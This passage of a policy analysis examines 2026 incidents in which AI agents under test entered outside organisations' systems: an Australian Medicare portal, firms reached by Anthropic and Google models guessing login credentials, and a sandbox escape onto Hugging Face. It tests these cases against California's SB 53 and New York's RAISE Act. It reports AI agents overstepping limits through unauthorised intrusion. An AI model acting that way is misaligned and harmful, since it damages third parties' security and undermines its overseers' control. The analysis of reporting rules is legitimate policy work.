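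Staff at the agency first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public less than two weeks before a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, where OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

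Anthropic's three incidents dated back to April. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI published an account of the attack on Hugging Face. It had identified all three incidents by the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything.

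Google's incidents happened in May and affected three companies. The security firm Irregular ran the test, as it had in Anthropic's case, and told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that it had notified the relevant laboratories in late July. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* instead reports that Google detected the incidents itself, also in July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about them. It said it had contacted the affected companies and, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, notified authorities, but the reports don't say when it did either.

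The fourth case concerns OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* disclosed that OpenAI was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. By 10 February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

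OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model lacked it. Nolan reported that California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding has become public since.

| Case | Event | Company knew | Those affected heard | Public heard |
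|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August (54 days later) | 10 September (29 days later) | Late September (about two weeks later) |
| Anthropic, three organisations | April onwards | 24 July (85 to 114 days after the first) | 27 July (3 days later), except one not yet reached | 30 July (3 days later) |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July (7 to 13 weeks later) | Date not public | 18 September (about seven weeks after Google knew) |
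| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February | 5 February | Not applicable | System card on 5 February; allegation by 10 February |

### Were these critical safety incidents?

California's SB 53 was in force throughout. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, so it applies to these cases only hypothetically, but its definition of a critical safety incident has the same four parts as SB 53's.

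Two of them, on model weights and on loss of control, apply only if somebody dies or is injured. The three sets of breaches did not involve stolen weights, and there are no reports that anyone was hurt.

Another part covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The breaches arguably count as cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, which AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists among the relevant kinds of conduct. But the known harm fell far short of the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The worst effect Anthropic found was access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. The statute defines the risk by the size of the harm, though a lawyer might argue that the risk materialises as soon as the dangerous conduct occurs, so that any resulting harm counts. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as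 property damage in either California's text or the New York State Senate's.

The remaining part covers models that deceive their own developer to subvert its controls, and it requires no injury. Anthropic reported no evidence that its models had deliberately tried to escape the test. Google did not regard its case as misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend. OpenAI does call its incidents misalignment, but the statute requires deception of the developer, and the published accounts of the Medicare breach describe none. The July attack on Hugging Face came closer because OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment, but a prosecutor would still have to show deception.

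All three sets of breaches were therefore arguably outside the definition, and none was clearly reportable in either state. The companies may have reported them anyway, but outsiders cannot check because incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law.

If the Midas Project was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI broke its duty to comply with its framework, and perhaps also the ban on false statements about compliance. But the case was not a critical safety incident, so OpenAI had no incident to report.

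Removing the condition of death or injury from the loss-of-control clause would help only partly. Neither Act defines loss of control, and Anthropic could argue that it never lost control because its models were following the test instructions. A clause covering any unauthorised entry by a model into another organisation's systems would have applied to the intrusions at all seven affected organisations, whether or not Anthropic had lost control.

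### Before the companies knew

Any account of what the three devices would have changed relies on the published dates and on guesses about how people would have behaved under rules that did not exist.

The longest delays came before anyone at the companies knew of the incidents. In the Medicare case, 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email had passed by 12 August, the date of OpenAI's record, though the company may have known slightly earlier. Having an officer, deadline or signature in place could not have led a company to report something that nobody there had noticed. The same is true of Anthropic between April and late July, and of Google from May until July.

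Anthropic provides a rough test of the accountable officer. Its Responsible Scaling Officer was in post throughout, with more authority than most proposals would give, yet the company took about three months to discover the first incident. This suggests that appointing an officer to answer for a framework will not reveal a failure that the framework was not designed to address. It does not show that such officers are useless, since keeping test environments sealed was not the main purpose of the scaling policy.

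The companies had the evidence. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, it found the first signs on the day it started and all three incidents by the next day. An officer who had ordered the same review in May would probably have found the April incidents. It is harder to say whether a reasonable officer would have ordered it, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines could reach the internet. Failing to order a review would have been much harder to excuse after 21 July, when OpenAI described its own models' escape.

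That publication probably did more to uncover the other incidents than any device inside the companies could have. Anthropic began its review in response to it and told Irregular what it had found on 27 July. Irregular alerted other laboratories at around the same time. OpenAI found the Australian breaches in a review that also followed the Hugging Face attack. A confidential report to California would not have prompted Anthropic to search its files, which is a good argument for a public register, although in this case a post on a company's website was enough.

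Thorough searches are expensive. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At that rate, a full year would cost more than $180 million. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. A rule whose deadline runs from the date of discovery gives a developer no reason to pay for a thorough search and some reason to avoid one.

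### Would a named officer have acted sooner?

An accountable officer could have made the most difference in the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email to Services Australia. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he also said that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

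The published accounts do not identify those people or show when anyone senior learned of the breach. On 21 August, nine days after the security team recorded it, OpenAI publicly proposed stricter safety requirements for California (Fortune (2026)). The people who wrote the proposal may not have known about the Medicare portal. If the company had required staff to report every such finding to one accountable officer, that officer would have known in August that a foreign government had not been told, and might have telephoned a senior official instead of writing to a general inbox.

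But the officer might have waited too. It is natural to want more facts before giving notice, and an officer who could be punished for an inaccurate notice would want them more than a security engineer would. Kwon said that OpenAI had since learned to inform people even when its information was partial. When another of its agents breached a New South Wales government system around the end of September, the company alerted the state within 48 hours. By then it was monitoring tests in real time and was under intense public scrutiny, so the new policy may not fully explain the faster notice. The 48-hour notice still shows that OpenAI did not need four weeks.

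A named officer would probably have changed little at Google. Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering, said that her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. A senior person was evidently handling the matter by September, and perhaps much earlier. Google said nothing publicly because it thought silence was justified, and an accountable officer could have reached the same view in good faith.

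### Would a deadline have forced publication?

If the incident definition had covered these breaches, the state deadlines would have fallen on the dates below. These dates are calculated as if OpenAI knew on 12 August and Google on 31 July, the latest dates consistent with the reports.

| | 72 hours (New York) | 15 days (California) | Actual publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 15 August | 27 August | Late September |
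| Anthropic | 27 July | 8 August | 30 July |
| Google | 3 August | 15 August | 18 September |

These deadlines, however, are for confidential reports to a state office. Neither Act requires the developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered. California may share incident reports with its own legislature, governor and agencies and with the federal government, but the text does not mention foreign governments. OpenAI could therefore have met California's deadline while Australia remained unaware. New York allows DIGIT to send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign governments.

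A separate duty to warn the affected organisation within 72 hours would have helped more. The Medicare portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach. If OpenAI had sent its email on 15 August and Services Australia had responded as quickly as it did, the agency would have taken the portal offline around 20 August instead of 15 September. An attacker could have used the same weakness in the meantime.

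The deadline for publication should be later than the deadline for the warning. On 18 September, the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. The agency had good reason to finish its checks first, but officials may also want to avoid embarrassment. The affected organisation should therefore not have an unlimited veto over publication. Someone outside both organisations could approve a short delay, as the US Attorney General can when listed companies have to disclose cyber incidents.

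According to press reports quoted in the Australian documents, OpenAI announced in mid-September that it would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. If those periods had run from 12 August, they would have ended on 20 and 28 August. The policy is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which incidents need a longer investigation.

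A deadline would have affected publication most at Google, which might otherwise have published nothing. The company argued that the breaches did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm, and compared them to a "bug bounty" programme (Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026)). The absence of harm is a fair point, and Irregular said the case revealed no new problem, since others had already disclosed similar ones. The bug bounty comparison is weaker, because a company that offers a bounty invites outsiders to look for flaws in its own systems, and nothing in the reports suggests that these three companies had invited Google's model.

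Anthropic's incidents came from tests by the same contractor, and Anthropic published them within a week of finding them. Both companies knew by the end of July, so the difference in publication was mainly a choice. A deadline would have removed that choice only if it applied automatically. If the rule covered "material" incidents and let the company decide which incidents were material, Google could have given the same reason for not filing.

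A 15-day deadline would have changed nothing for Anthropic. A 72-hour public deadline would have fallen on the day Anthropic notified the organisations, leaving them no time to respond. Anthropic published before it had reached the third organisation, but it protected all three by not naming them.

Even a strict deadline depends heavily on the developer's honesty. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that SB 53 had no systematic way to verify compliance and would rely on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That prediction has held up well, since the public learned of Google's incidents from a newspaper and a watchdog raised the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation.

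### Could the executives have signed truthfully?

If executives at the three companies had each signed an annual statement on 15 July 2026 covering the year to 30 June, they would have signed before their companies discovered the breaches, according to the published dates. The statement "we know of no case in which our models entered another organisation's systems without permission" would have been true as far as these incidents were concerned. A statement that no such case had occurred would have been false at all three companies, even though nobody had lied.

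A clause about procedures would have been harder to sign. Anthropic later acknowledged that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. An executive asked to certify that the company had procedures for detecting such breaches, and had tested them, would have needed to ask for evidence. A quick search of old test records could then have uncovered the April incidents before July. This is the most plausible way any of the devices could have led to earlier discovery of the incidents, but it would have worked only if whoever drafted the form had thought of a failure that the companies themselves had overlooked.

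By the end of 2026, all three companies knew what had happened. They might still be able to sign a clean statement for the calendar year, because the breaches may not have violated their frameworks. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally and how it responds to critical safety incidents. A company could do both and still have left a test machine connected to the internet. An annual statement would record these events only if its annex required a list of all known unauthorised entries, whether or not the framework forbade them.

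A signatory would have been in a different position in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because OpenAI knew the relevant facts on the day of release. The company could have signed a statement of full compliance based on its own reading of the framework, and the Midas Project would have called that statement false. OpenAI described the wording as ambiguous, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that it did not look ambiguous to him. A signature could not have settled that disagreement, and having to sign might only have encouraged OpenAI's lawyers to write down the more convenient reading.

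A second disagreement concerned the model's abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In an honest statement, OpenAI could have certified which tests it had run and what they had shown, and presented its conclusion about autonomy as a judgement. Readers would then have known that compliance depended on that judgement, although they could have learned most of this from the system card.

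An accountable officer and a public register would have been more useful here than an annual self-certified compliance statement. The officer could have been required to decide what the clause meant before the release and sign that decision. OpenAI instead explained its reading in the document it published with the model. If that explanation amounted to a material change to the framework, SB 53 gave the company until 7 March to publish the revised text, 30 days after customers had received the model. A register on which changes took effect only when filed would have required OpenAI to file the narrower wording before relying on it. The company could still have released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, but the argument would have been about whether the narrower commitment was safe enough, rather than what the old one meant.
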